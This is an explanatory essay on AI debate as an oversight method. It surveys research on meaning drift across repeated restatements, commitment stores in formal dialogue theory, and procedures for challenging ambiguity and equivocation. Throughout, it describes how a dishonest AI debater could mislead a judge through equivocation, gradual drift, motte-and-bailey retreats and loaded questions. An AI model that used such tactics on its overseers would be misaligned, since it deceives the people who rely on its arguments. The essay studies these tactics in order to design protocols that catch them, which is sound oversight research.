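A separate model measured accuracy by breaking each version into small factual claims and checking them against the original. When two models shared the translation and each round passed through four other languages, the score fell to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth round and to 0.04 by the hundredth. The score fell much more slowly when a single model translated only through French.

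The same team also asked models to rephrase 30 news articles in English while preserving their full meaning, which is closer to what debaters do. The texts still lost facts steadily over 100 rounds, and lost them fastest when three different models took part. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so stronger debaters might lose much less. Stricter instructions against changes also reduced the loss in the translation tests.

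### Why comparing neighbours misses drift

A simple calculation shows how small risks accumulate. Suppose debaters restate a claim 20 times, and each restatement has a 0.97 probability of preserving the meaning, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 preserve it is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

A judge who examines any one pair of neighbouring claims has good reason to trust it, but will be wrong almost half the time if they trust the whole chain for that reason. This estimate leaves out the small chance that one mistake reverses another.

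Real restatements are not independent. Mohamed and colleagues found that when they removed nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. A dishonest debater could instead increase the drift by pushing every restatement in the same direction.

The calculation also treats each step as either preserving the meaning or breaking it, so a sufficiently careful judge could find the break. But the meaning may change gradually, with no single break to find. If each change is too small for the judge to notice, every neighbouring pair will pass, however long the chain is. The judge may see the total change by comparing the first claim with the last.

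That comparison can also fail, because a claim might grow stronger halfway along the chain, support another node there, and return to its original meaning by the end. It is safer to compare the original with every later version that supports something.

### Measurements in debates between models

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied a related problem in discussions between language models. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each playing a different expert, discussed a task for seven turns and voted on an answer after every turn. They were working together rather than defending opposite answers. The researchers defined "problem drift" as a fall in the score of the group's answer from one turn to a later one, and measured it on ten sets of tasks. These are five of them:

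| Task | Score fell at some point | Final score below first score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA) | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Filling in a missing word (WinoGrande) | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 20.8% | 11.8% |
| Translation (WMT19) | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Paraphrasing a sentence (ETPC) | 88.6% | 69.5% |

Comparing only the first and last turns can miss problems in between, as the gap between the columns shows. In the instruction-following tasks, many discussions went wrong and then recovered before the last turn.

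The high figures for translation and paraphrase are poor evidence that meaning changed, because any fall in score counts, even one caused by a harmless change of wording. In one example, the group changed "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" to "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending". The meaning barely changed, but a score based on matching words with a reference translation fell from 56.59 to 0.

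Becker and colleagues also measured how far the discussion had moved from the wording of the task, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. This measure had almost no correlation with the fall in scores (0.024, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A discussion can reach a right or wrong answer however far it moves from the question. Neither measure tracks whether a particular term kept its meaning.

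A language model also compared answers from neighbouring turns and flagged any that had become worse. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it caught 57% of drift cases, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. Drift was rare on these questions, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false warnings than correct ones. The judge was the same model as the debaters, and it looked for worse answers rather than changed meanings. A judge that looked for changed meanings might do better, but it would have the same problem with false alarms if most restatements were harmless.

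### When the language leaves the meaning open

Comparing later uses with the original helps only if the original was reasonably definite. The Dutch case of W.B. shows how a common word can fail this test. Consider a series of cases:

1. A man sits at the wheel and steers with the engine running.
2. He sits at the wheel and steers while the car rolls downhill with the engine off.
3. He walks beside the car and pushes it with the engine running, as W.B. did.
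4. He walks beside it and pushes it with the engine off.

The first is clearly driving and the last probably is not, but the meaning of "drive" does not settle where the line between them falls. In *Muscarello*, the court could consult newspapers because reporters often write about people carrying guns in cars. Few people need a word for what W.B. did, so ordinary usage is less helpful there.

Van Laar imagines a judge who settles the matter by asking what the word covers in the law that W.B. is accused of breaking. When a term is this open, a debate also has to fix its meaning for the purpose at hand. Until then, each debater can count W.B. as inside or outside the term, whichever suits the current node, and their opponent has no earlier meaning to hold them to.

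### Telling refinement from drift

Fixing a boundary changes what a node means, but the change is a legitimate refinement if the old wording allowed the new meaning. Van Laar adapts a test for this from the philosopher Arne Naess. In a given context, a new wording is less ambiguous than an old one if it can express only some of the propositions the old one could, and no others.

Rewording "Your passport will not arrive in time" as "Your passport will be late with the ordinary service" passes this test because it keeps one of the original readings and removes the other. Alice's move from "Passports are taking longer than usual" to "Passports are arriving late" fails because a passport can take longer than usual and still arrive before its owner needs it.

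The test also solves the problem of long chains. If the readings of each wording are all among those of the wording before it, the readings of the last are all among those of the first. A judge can therefore check only neighbouring pairs and still be confident about how the last wording relates to the first, which would not be true if each pair were merely similar. Such a chain must also be fairly short, because each refinement removes at least one reading. A claim with four readings allows at most three refinements before one reading is left.

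A debater can call something a clarification when it fails the test, so the judge still has to check.

Some changes that fail the test are still improvements. Suppose Bob has written "The expedited service takes two weeks to deliver a passport", then learns that the two weeks cover only processing and the post takes another three days. He should write "The expedited service takes 17 days to deliver a passport", even though nobody could have read the old sentence that way. This is a new claim, so he has to give evidence for it and check every link that relied on the passport arriving within two weeks.

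## Commitment stores in formal dialogue theory

Formal dialogue theory treats a discussion as a game with exact rules. Each debater has a commitment store, which is a public list of what that debater has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Each move can add or remove items, so anyone who knows the rules and has seen the moves can work out what is on each list. A judge needs this information to compare a claim with its later versions.

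### Hamblin and his successors

Charles Hamblin set out the idea of commitment stores in *Fallacies*, the 1970 book that also contains the presumption of constant meaning. He was studying dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his definition of one as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". In the simplest case, two people speak in turn, and rules limit what each may say next. For example, if one asks "Is it the case that p?", the other must answer "p", "It is not the case that p" or "I'm not sure that p".

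Jim Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in Sydney in 1968, argues in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011) that Hamblin was less interested in cataloguing fallacies than in rebuilding logic around conversation. Fallacies were useful because they exposed gaps in ordinary logic. The standard model of a proof, for instance, has no rule against circular reasoning or equivocation. In the Advanced Reasoning Forum's reprint of *Fallacies* (1970), the chapter on formal dialogue comes just before the final chapter, on equivocation.

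In Mackenzie's account of such a game, someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not deny that Socrates is mortal, and must agree if asked. They can take back either premise, and may then deny the conclusion. The rules therefore depend on the person's current commitments, which the store records.

Mackenzie published his own dialogue system in 1979, and others built on it. *Commitment in Dialogue*, by Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe (SUNY Press, 1995), examines when people have to stand by a commitment and when they may retract it. Prakken's *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (2006) put many of these systems into a common notation, which makes it easier to see where they differ.

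### Commitments are not beliefs

Walton asks whether a commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does in a discussion. Hamblin took the second view, and preferred to speak of what people accept rather than what they believe. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who knows he is guilty but maintains his innocence throughout a trial, and so is committed to a claim he does not believe.

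Commitment stores suit AI debate, where one system may have to defend an answer it has good reason to think false. The judge can hold a debater to a claim without knowing whether the debater believes it. Some dialogue systems for software agents allow an agent to assert a claim only if its private beliefs supply an argument for it. A judge who sees only the debate could not tell whether a debater obeyed that rule.

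A store is not a list of truths either. If both debaters are mistaken about something, it can sit in both stores unchallenged.

### How moves change a store

The table compares the rules of DL3, a system that Girle developed from Mackenzie's work, with the rules that Prakken found throughout the literature. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes DL3's main rules. The names of the six moves in the other column are Prakken's. P and Q stand for sentences.

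| Move | Effect in DL3 | Effect under Prakken's common rules |
|---|---|---|
| State P | Adds P to both stores, unless the statement answers a challenge | *Claim*: adds P to the speaker's store |
| Ask why P | Adds the challenge to both stores. Adds P to the hearer's store if it is missing. Removes P, and any recorded justification containing it, from the speaker's store | *Why*: no change |
| Defend Q by giving P as a reason | Adds P, "if P then Q" and a record of the justification to both stores. Removes the challenge to Q from both | *Since*: adds the reasons to the speaker's store. Some systems also add Q or "if P then Q" |
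| Accept P | Needs no separate move, because silence counts as acceptance | *Concede*: adds P to the speaker's store |
| Withdraw P | Removes P from the speaker's store | *Retract*: removes P from the speaker's store |
| Ask whether P | Asks for the hearer's view | *Question*: asks for the hearer's view, with no standard effect on the stores |
| Demand that the hearer resolve a conflict | The hearer has to withdraw something or accept what follows from their commitments | Not one of the six moves |

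Prakken's rules are easy to write as set operations. If C is the speaker's store before a move, the store becomes C ∪ {P} after the speaker claims or concedes P, and C − {P} after the speaker retracts P. After the speaker gives reasons, the store contains at least the members of C and those reasons.

Prakken applies the rules to a short argument between Paul and Olga. Paul claims his car is safe, and when Olga asks why, he says it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but claims the car is not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers said so but calls them unreliable. Olga then points to the car's high top speed, and Paul gives up his claim.

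By the end, Paul's store contains the airbag, the newspaper reports and the unreliability of newspapers, but no longer his original claim. Olga's contains the airbag, the reports, the top speed and her claim that the car is not safe. Both stores include the airbag, although Paul offered it as a reason and Olga only conceded it.

### Where the systems differ

Dialogue systems disagree mainly about whether hearers who stay silent are committed to what they were told. In Mackenzie's 1979 system, a claim enters the hearer's store as well as the speaker's, and stays there until the hearer challenges it. DL3 has a similar rule, on the theory that people mostly believe what others tell them and should speak up if they don't. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2013) describes a system for scientific debates about whether a chemical causes cancer. In that system, an assertion enters only the speaker's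 store, and others have to accept it explicitly before it enters theirs.

Treating silence as consent would be risky in AI debate. Under the 2019 rules, the judge can trust whatever both debaters accept. An honest debater limited to 250 characters cannot object to everything, so the judge could take a false claim as agreed because the debater had no space to dispute it.

Debaters can also exploit DL3's rule for challenges. If Bob asks Alice why no passport service is fast enough, the claim that none is fast enough goes into Alice's store even if she never made it. She can withdraw or deny it, but doing so takes up her next move. An opponent could use loaded questions like this to push someone from a modest claim to an extreme one. Recording only what debaters themselves assert or concede avoids the problem.

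Systems also differ in how they treat concessions. Walton and Krabbe separate concessions from assertions within each store and require speakers to defend only their assertions. If Bob concedes for the sake of argument that the ordinary service is slow, Alice can rely on the concession but cannot demand that he give evidence for it.

In McBurney and Parsons's system, each entry also carries a degree of support. One possible scale runs from "certain" through "confirmed", "probable", "plausible" and "supported" to "open". This could expose a debater who defends a claim as plausible and then uses it as if it were confirmed. But when a participant revises a degree of support, the new value replaces the old one in the store, so a judge who sees only the latest version would not know that the claim had been strengthened.

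### Contradictions and resolution demands

A commitment store need not be closed under logic, meaning it need not contain everything that follows from its contents. It also need not be consistent. As *Dialethic Dialogue* explains, an inconsistency matters only when another participant notices it and demands that the speaker resolve it.

DL3 allows a resolution demand in two situations. In one, the hearer is committed to statements that plainly contradict each other, and must withdraw at least one. In the other, the hearer has just withdrawn or challenged a statement that follows immediately from their other commitments. The hearer must give up one of those commitments or accept the statement.

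Paul's retraction illustrates the second kind. Under Walton and Krabbe's rule for giving reasons, his store would also contain "if my car has an airbag, it is safe". When he withdraws the claim that his car is safe, he is still committed to this conditional and to the car having an airbag, which together imply that the car is safe. If the system also had DL3's resolution rule, Olga could demand that he drop one of these two commitments or return to his claim. Under the common rules alone, he could keep both commitments without returning to it.

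The word "immediately" limits how much a participant has to infer at once. In Mackenzie's system, the statements p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" immediately imply q, but not r. To use r, a critic must first bring q into the discussion. A store can therefore contain a contradiction that no participant may act on yet, because deriving it takes several steps.

Other designers are stricter about consistency. McBurney and Parsons require participants to retract a claim before asserting its negation, and an earlier system of Prakken's requires every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) overgeneralize in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* when they say that dialogue games require each participant to stay consistent throughout, since DL3 and Mackenzie's system do not require this.

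For AI debate, the more permissive approach has an advantage. A ban on contradiction requires someone to check every new claim against all the earlier ones, and the judge has no time for that. With resolution demands, the opponent does the searching, and the opponent understands the subject and gains by finding a conflict. The judge then has to check only the few sentences the opponent picks out.

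Both sides still have to agree on what counts as a contradiction. DL3 does not let anyone withdraw a basic principle of logic, and the philosopher John Woods objected that people who disagree about such a principle cannot use the system to debate it. Mackenzie and Graham Priest suggested a looser approach, in which an immediate inconsistency is any set of statements that exposes whoever accepts it to a resolution demand. Debate designers could then write their own list of conflicts, though someone who rejects the list could complain that it settles the dispute in advance.

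### The primes argument in a store

The argument that there are five primes up to 10 shows what a store can reveal. Suppose the stores follow Prakken's common rules, with resolution demands added. The dishonest debater makes the root claim, gives two nodes and a link in its support, and then answers a challenge to each node. Their store grows as follows:

| Stage of the debate | Sentences added to the dishonest debater's store | Visible conflict |
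|---|---|---|
| Root claim | "There are 5 primes up to 10" | None |
| Reasons for the root claim | "There are 3 primes between 0 and 5"; "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10"; "The two intervals do not overlap, so the counts add up" | None |
| Ground for the first node | "They are 2, 3 and 5" | None |
| Ground for the second node | "They are 5 and 7" | The number 5 is in both lists, but the intervals supposedly do not overlap |

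When the store holds only the root claim and the reasons for it, it looks consistent, since three plus two is five and no sentence contradicts another. The word "between" appears twice, but the store doesn't record which numbers it covers.

The first ground does not change this. The list "2, 3 and 5" shows that the interval from 0 to 5 includes its upper end, which is a reasonable way to count. The conflict appears only when the debater gives the second list. The honest debater can then point to three commitments: 5 is between 0 and 5, 5 is between 5 and 10, and no number is in both intervals.

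Strictly, the store contains the two lists, not these exact sentences about 5. A store does not automatically include what logically follows from its contents, so the honest debater may first have to ask whether 5 is in each interval. If the dishonest debater answers "no" to either question, they contradict one of their own lists. If they answer "yes" to both, they contradict the link.

Once the honest debater demands a resolution, the dishonest debater must either drop 5 from one of the lists, which makes that node false, or admit that the intervals overlap, which breaks the link.

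A retraction removes only the retracted sentence from the speaker's commitment store. If the dishonest debater withdraws "They are 5 and 7", the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10 stays in the store, although it has lost its support. The honest debater has to challenge that claim again to make the dishonest debater defend or withdraw it.

A recursive debate might never reach this point. Suppose the next round takes up only the first node. The honest debater asks for the primes between 0 and 5, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and the judge finds the list correct. Because nobody asks for the primes between 5 and 10, the second list never enters the store, and 5 appears only once. The dishonest debater wins the round and the debate, even if the judge reads the whole store carefully.

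Asking for both grounds before the debate splits would solve the problem here, because each list takes only a few characters. In a physics debate it would take much more text, since a debater might need a paragraph to explain what a phrase means. Shaheen and colleagues mention a related device, the "question store", which other designers introduced for agents that build an argument together. It lists the premises the participants still have to prove. In the primes debate, the judge could at least see from such a list that nobody had yet examined the second node.

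### A store holds sentences

The store exposed the fault in the primes argument because the debater's explanations fixed the meaning of "between". A store's entries are sentences, and the rules compare them by wording and logical form. If a sentence has two readings, the store does not record which one the speaker meant. It can reveal a shift in meaning only when it also contains explanations that distinguish the readings.

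Not every explanation does this. If the dishonest debater had defended the first node by saying "I checked every number between 0 and 5", the store would have gained a sentence but no information about whether 5 was included. The lists worked because nobody disputes what "5" means. In a debate about ice or passports, an explanation may contain words as ambiguous as the ones it is supposed to explain.

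Even clear explanations may not produce a contradiction. Suppose Bob asks Alice why the passport will not arrive in time, and she says that the ordinary service takes six weeks. He then asks why this rules out Bali, and she says that no service can deliver the passport before the trip. She has defended the node on a weak reading and the link on a strong one, but both explanations could be true.

The motte-and-bailey pattern often has this form. When the bailey implies the motte, a debater can consistently hold both, so a check for contradictions will not find the pattern. The store is still useful to Bob because Alice states the strong claim plainly in her second explanation. He can challenge it directly and show that the expedited service takes only two weeks.

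Stores can also show contradictions where there are none. An honest debater might say "The passport will be late" about the ordinary service and "The passport will not be late" about the expedited one. Both statements are true as the debater meant them, but they look contradictory in the store. Under DL3, the debater answers a resolution demand by withdrawing one of the statements, and would then have to restate it more precisely. A rule that let the debater answer by distinguishing the two meanings would be fairer.

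Rules about repetition have the same weakness. DL3 forbids stating a sentence that is already in both stores, which prevents some pointless repetition but would not have stopped the physics debaters from repeating themselves in slightly different words. A system that compares meanings can make the opposite mistake. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had a language model maintain stores under Prakken's rules and discard any new claim that it judged "semantically similar" to an old one. This keeps the stores short, but a claim whose meaning has drifted slightly is also similar to the original, so the model might discard the wording that would have revealed the change.

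### Stores, graphs and transcripts

The same debate can produce all three kinds of record. They differ in what they keep and in how a retraction appears:

| Record | What it keeps | What a retraction looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text transcript | Everything the debaters said, in order | A later remark, while the original claim stays where it was |
| Commitment store | What each debater currently stands by | The claim disappears from that debater's list |
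| Argument graph | The claims, and which of them support or attack which | Depends on the design: the node may disappear, or stay with a mark showing that the debater withdrew it |

A transcript contains everything needed to spot a shift, including the context that shows how a debater was using a word. But the reader has to find the relevant passages and work out which claims the debaters still hold. Someone who reads Paul's opening statement but not the end of the transcript will think he still considers his car safe.

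A plain store solves that problem by leaving out the history. In Prakken's formal definition, a store's contents after a move depend only on the move and the contents just before it. Two debates that reach the same store by different routes therefore look identical from then on. Paul's final store doesn't show that he ever called his car safe, so if he said it again, the claim would look new.

This makes it hard to catch a debater who retreats to the motte and later returns to the bailey. DL3 keeps somewhat more information. Its entries include the speaker and step, and it records which reason a speaker gave for which claim. But this shows the order only of statements still in the store, and a judge also needs to see those that were removed.

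An argument graph shows what a retraction affects. When Bob learns that the expedited service takes 17 days rather than two weeks, his store loses one sentence and gains another. The graph shows every claim that relied on the passport arriving within two weeks, so the judge can see which ones need a new argument. The graph does not necessarily show who accepts a node. Paul and Olga are both committed to the airbag, but a graph with a single airbag node would not show this unless its designers added labels for the two debaters.

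Each node could combine these records by listing the debaters committed to it, the explanation each gave when challenged, and the turn in which they gave it. Marking withdrawn claims instead of deleting them would let the judge see that Bob had once said two weeks, and notice if he later relied on that figure again.

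## Dialogue rules for challenging an ambiguous claim

A commitment store holds sentences, so it cannot show which reading a debater had in mind. Dialogue theorists therefore added moves that let a participant interrupt the argument, point out that a sentence has several readings, and add a clearer sentence to the store. These moves differ mainly in how much the challenger must prove and in what happens to the disputed sentence in the meantime.

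### Equivocation as a point of order

Hamblin proposed treating a charge of equivocation as a point of order, which is a move about the conduct of a discussion rather than its topic. His dialogues have no chairman to rule on the charge, but as Mackenzie explains, they still separate procedural points from substantive ones.

Mac Neil (1993), in *The Fallacy of Equivocation*, describes how Hamblin looked for an external test of whether a word has kept its meaning, considered four candidates and rejected them all. Hamblin then suggested studying the part that charges of equivocation play in a discussion, and wrote that "a theory of charges, objections, or points of order" had to come first. Mac Neil thinks this looks like giving up on the problem, since an accuser still has to show how the meaning changed. That is true, but a procedure can at least settle who has to show it and what the other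 side may reply. Macagno cites Mackenzie (2007) for the similar view that people have to resolve equivocation through rules they agree on for their particular dialogue.

The philosopher Erik Krabbe, whose work van Laar draws on, distinguishes criticizing an argument as mistaken from criticizing it as inadmissible, and counts only the second as a point of order. If Bob says the passport will arrive on time, he is disputing Alice's node. If he says he can't tell which passport service she means, he is raising a point of order, and more evidence about delays would not answer him.

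### Drawing a distinction

Ambiguity causes the most trouble for someone who has already accepted the ambiguous claim. In Hamblin's argument about lawbreaking, the opponent has accepted that everything the law prescribes is obligatory and that failing to do what is obligatory deserves disapproval. If she still refuses to disapprove of lawbreaking, the proponent can accuse her of inconsistency and back this with a proof in predicate logic. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* points out that several dialogue systems, including some of Mackenzie's own, leave her with no reply.

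Mackenzie's remedy, which he published in 1988, is a move called *Distinguo*, Latin for "I distinguish". The opponent says that "obligatory" has a legal sense and a moral sense, then replaces her two commitments with more precise ones:

- Everything the law prescribes is *legally* obligatory.
- We should disapprove when someone fails to do what is *morally* obligatory.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the premises share no term. Until the participants decide otherwise, every later statement containing "obligatory" must carry a label showing which sense it uses.

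Mackenzie concluded that drawing a distinction is rather different from giving a definition, and the example suggests why. A definition normally gives a word one meaning for everyone to use, whereas the opponent keeps both meanings and says which one applies to each of her existing commitments. If she had defined "obligatory" as "morally obligatory", her first commitment would have become a claim she never meant to accept. She also does not have to explain fully what either kind of obligation is. Drawing a distinction would have helped the debaters who disagreed about "the iceberg", since it is much easier to say whether the word includes the trapped air than to define it.

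ICAR, a French research laboratory, considers a distinction justified when people already recognise it and a dictionary or encyclopedia records it. For example, "metal" can refer to a chemical element or to an alloy. This standard is a sensible safeguard against invented distinctions, but it would not cover a phrase that a debater has just coined to explain a physics problem.

An opponent can also draw a distinction that fails to block the argument. Suppose a proponent argues that Donald is a duck, that ducks are female, and that Donald is therefore female. "Duck" can mean any duck or only a female one. The opponent can block the argument by saying that Donald is a duck in the general sense, and that only ducks in the narrow sense are female. If she swaps the senses, the conclusion still follows, because every duck in the narrow sense is also a duck in the general sense. *The Use Of Ambiguous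 Expressions In Discussions* therefore lets the proponent appeal to such relations between meanings.

Van Laar's main reservation is that *Distinguo* places no real burden of proof on the person who uses it, so an opponent could use it to escape almost any commitment. His own system requires more of the critic than *Distinguo* does.

### The ambiguity complaint step by step

Van Laar's system, Ambiguity Dialectics, distinguishes between breaking a norm and breaking a rule. A proponent who uses an ambiguous sentence breaks a norm, and can repair the damage if the other side complains. Using the same sentence again while the complaint stands breaks a rule. Van Laar compares breaking a norm to a nasty tackle in soccer, after which the match resumes with a free kick. He compares breaking a rule to bringing a second ball onto the pitch, because a player who does that is no longer playing soccer.

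The procedure has these steps:

1. The proponent gives an argument. The reasons enter the proponent's store, and so does the link, in the form "if these reasons hold, so does the conclusion".
2. In the next move, the critic may complain that a sentence S in the argument is ambiguous. The critic has to word each of its readings separately, as S1, S2 and so on.
3. The complaint enters the critic's own store, because it is now the critic who has something to defend. The proponent may not use S until the critic withdraws the complaint.
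4. The proponent may test whether S can really have these readings. If they fail the test, the critic has to withdraw, and the proponent may repeat the original argument. If they pass, the proponent has to restate the argument at once. The proponent can also skip the test and go straight to a restatement.
5. To restate the argument, the proponent repeats everything argued so far, replacing S wherever it occurs. The new wording can be the critic's or the proponent's own.
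6. If the proponent chose the new wording, the critic may test it. If it fails, the proponent has to use the critic's wording.
7. The proponent's store loses its old contents. The links of the restated argument go in, along with the reasons that do not rest on further reasons.

The restatement exposes an equivocation. A debater using the schema that Barnes and colleagues described defends the node X as X1, which is true, but defends the link as if X meant X2. Van Laar's system builds the link from the words of the node, so after a restatement the commitment store contains either X1 and "if X1 then Y" or X2 and "if X2 then Y". One sentence in each pair is false, and the critic can challenge it without saying anything more about meaning.

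When S appears under several claims, the proponent may replace it with S1 in one place and S2 in another. This splits a shared node, and it is legitimate as long as the proponent can defend both new sentences.

The complaint also lets the critic return to earlier steps. Ordinarily, the critic may challenge only part of the argument the proponent has just given, so a critic who asks for the grounds of one node cannot later ask about its neighbour, much as in a recursive debate. A restated argument contains all the earlier steps, so the critic can then challenge any link in it, or any reason the proponent has not yet supported.

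Emptying the store also removes the ambiguous sentence from the record, which is another reason for an argument graph to mark claims as withdrawn instead of deleting them.

### The heavier charge

A critic who suspects equivocation can charge the proponent with it, which goes further than complaining of ambiguity. The critic names S and its readings as before, but also promises to win the discussion whatever restatement the proponent offers. The proponent challenges this promise by restating the argument. The charge counts as upheld if the critic wins, and as withdrawn if the critic has to concede the proponent's thesis.

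Van Laar thinks people need both moves, because someone who only wants to know what a sentence means should not have to predict the outcome of the discussion.

His rules for winning do not suit AI debate. The proponent loses by withdrawing the thesis, and the critic loses by accepting it. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no reason to do either, so a judge would have to decide whether the critic kept the promise. The judge would also need to rule within a fixed number of turns, because a proponent could otherwise block the charge by never giving up.

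### The rules applied to node B

In the primes debate, node B is "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10". The honest debater, acting as critic, complains that this could mean two things:

- There are 2 primes between 5 and 10, counting 5.
- There are 2 primes between 5 and 10, not counting 5.

Both readings of the sentence are reasonable, so they pass the test and the proponent has to restate the argument. If the proponent chooses "not counting 5", node B is false, because 7 is the only prime left. The critic can challenge node B and ask for the second prime.

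"Counting 5" is the better choice for the proponent because it makes node B true and lets the proponent equivocate with node A alone. Node A is still "There are 3 primes between 0 and 5", which doesn't specify whether 5 counts. If the critic attacks node A, the proponent can count 5. If the critic attacks the link, the proponent can say that the first interval stops just before 5.

The critic therefore needs to make a second complaint, about node A. The proponent can then restate the two nodes in four combinations, but the argument fails in all of them. Counting 5 in both nodes breaks the link, and any other choice makes at least one node false.

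In this debate the critic could safely make the heavier charge from the start, because four combinations are easy to check. In a dispute about melting ice, the critic might not be able to list every reading the proponent could offer, so promising to defeat them all would be much riskier.

### Why a proven ambiguity is not a proven fallacy

Hamblin's argument about the law shows why the critic's promise can fail. After the opponent has distinguished the legal sense of "obligatory" from the moral one, the argument may seem finished. *The Use Of Ambiguous Expressions In Discussions* describes several ways in which the proponent can still defend it, besides the reply that "obligatory" meant "required by law or morality" throughout:

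- **Choose one sense and defend the missing premise.** The proponent can take "obligatory" in the moral sense and argue that we are morally obliged to do what the law prescribes.
- **Show that the distinction makes no difference.** If the proponent can defend both premises in both senses, the participants can go back to using the word without a label.
- **Deny that the senses differ.** Someone who thinks that legal and moral obligation are the same thing can say so, but then has to defend the claim that everything the law prescribes is also morally obligatory.
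- **Draw another distinction.** The proponent can grant that breaking the law does not always deserve moral disapproval, and say that "disapprove" also has a general sense that includes legal disapproval.

Any of these replies may fail, and some leave the proponent with a harder premise to defend, but each gives the opponent a definite claim to dispute. The paper concludes that Hamblin's argument is a clear example of a fallacy only when the proponent has no reasonable reply to the opponent.

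The same paper gives a test for whether an ambiguity matters. A sentence is precise enough for a discussion if the listener would accept it on every relevant reading, or reject it on every relevant reading. Its example is "The *Santa Maria* was a fast ship". If this means fast compared with a modern sailing boat, it needs no further clarification, because the listener rejects it whether it refers to the speed the ship could reach or the speed at which it actually sailed. If it means fast for the fifteenth century, it does need further clarification, because the listener accepts that the ship could sail fast but thinks that it sailed slowly to stay with much smaller ships.

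A judge could apply this test to complaints in an AI debate. Node B is true on one reading and false on the other, so the complaint deserves an answer. If a node is true on both readings and the link works on both, the judge can let the node stand.

### When a verdict of equivocation is justified

Mac Neil asks when a critic may go beyond raising a suspicion and conclude that people should reject an argument because it equivocates. He gives five conditions, and requires all of them:

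1. Someone has drawn a conclusion from one or more premises.
2. An expression occurs at least twice in the argument, with different meanings.
3. If it had the same meaning each time, the conclusion would follow.
4. Because it has different meanings, the conclusion does not follow.
5. Nobody can seriously dispute that the meaning changed.

The fourth condition excludes harmless changes of meaning. For example, a short is a small, strong drink, and people can drink a small amount in a short time, so they can drink a short in a short time. "Short" changes meaning in this argument, but the conclusion still follows.

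Mac Neil added the fifth condition because an unproven accusation can unfairly turn an audience against a good argument. One of his examples is an argument about abortion whose premises are that killing innocent human beings is wrong and that a fetus is an innocent human being. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren objected that "human being" refers to a genetic category in one premise and to members of the moral community in the other. A defender can reply that anyone who is genetically human belongs to the moral community, so the phrase means the same thing in both premises. Mac Neil does not take a side, but says that while this dispute continues, a charge of equivocation can start a discussion about the phrase but cannot justify rejecting the argument.

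He concedes that few real arguments may meet all five conditions, but he thinks those that use technical terms are the most likely to. In statistics, a "significant" result is probably not due to chance, but in ordinary speech "significant" means important, and readers can easily confuse the two. Debates on specialised questions are likely to contain many such words.

Mac Neil and van Laar disagree about how equivocation relates to ambiguity. Van Laar holds that someone who equivocates has always used a sentence that the listener cannot narrow to one reading. Mac Neil replies in effect that each premise may be perfectly clear in its own context. In his example, "Everything that runs has feet; rivers run; therefore rivers have feet," the meaning of "run" is clear in each premise. If he is right, a critic in an AI debate who checks each node separately for unclear wording will miss some equivocations,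 and needs to compare the different uses of a term.

The fifth condition would be dangerous in a zero-sum debate if the debaters themselves decided what was open to dispute, because a dishonest debater could escape every verdict by denying that the meaning had changed. As a partial solution, Mac Neil suggests making people choose between their premises and their claim to have used a word consistently. The dishonest debater in the primes debate faces this choice after listing 5 in both intervals. A judge can then see that the denial is no longer serious without waiting for the debater to admit it.

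### Who decides what a sentence can mean

Van Laar's test depends on an imaginary device he calls an "utterance meaning machine". The participants give it the disputed sentence, the proposed readings and information about the context. The result is negative if two of the readings mean the same thing in that context, or if the sentence cannot have one of the readings. Otherwise it is positive. He remarks that the human brain is like such a machine, except that its results are not public and do not bind anyone.

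Mac Neil imagines a similar procedure for detecting a change of meaning. If people had a complete list of the meanings of every expression, they could write out all the interpretations of each premise and discard the implausible ones. If a word then had no remaining meaning common to both premises, its meaning would have changed. Mac Neil calls this procedure an impossible idealisation of what people do when they read in context.

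The language does not always settle the matter, as the word "drive" in the case of W.B. shows. Van Laar's machine gives a positive result in such cases, so whoever proposed the reading gets the benefit of the doubt. This favours the critic when the critic proposes the readings, because the proponent is trying to persuade the critic and should adapt to how the critic understands the words. It favours the proponent when the proponent offers different wording.

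In an AI debate, the judge or a separate language model would have to do the machine's job. That job is narrower than deciding who is right about the topic. For node B, the judge needs to know only whether "between 5 and 10" can be read both as including 5 and as excluding it. But a physics debater might propose readings that differ in a way the judge does not understand, and the judge would then have to rely on one of the debaters to explain the difference.

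If the judge wrongly allows a complaint, an honest proponent has to rewrite a sentence, whereas if the judge wrongly rejects one, the critic has to withdraw it and the proponent can go on using both readings. Van Laar's leniency in open cases therefore seems right for AI debate too, if the debate has some other protection against frivolous complaints.

### Words, sentences and the critic's own claims

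The primes debate needed a second complaint because van Laar's system treats whole sentences as its smallest units. It represents nodes A and B by unrelated letters and cannot record that both contain "between". A word that occurs in ten nodes could require ten complaints. *Distinguo* handles this better by attaching a label to the word and requiring that label wherever the word appears.

Working with sentences also makes the ban on S easy to evade. After the critic complains about "There are 2 primes between 5 and 10", the proponent might later write "Between 5 and 10 there are 2 primes". The new sentence has the same ambiguity, but a program that searched for the exact original would not find it.

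Debate designers could combine the two approaches. The critic would name an ambiguous expression and every node where it matters, and the proponent would have to replace it in all of them at once. A program could check that nothing else in the argument had changed, but a judge or a model would still have to notice paraphrases.

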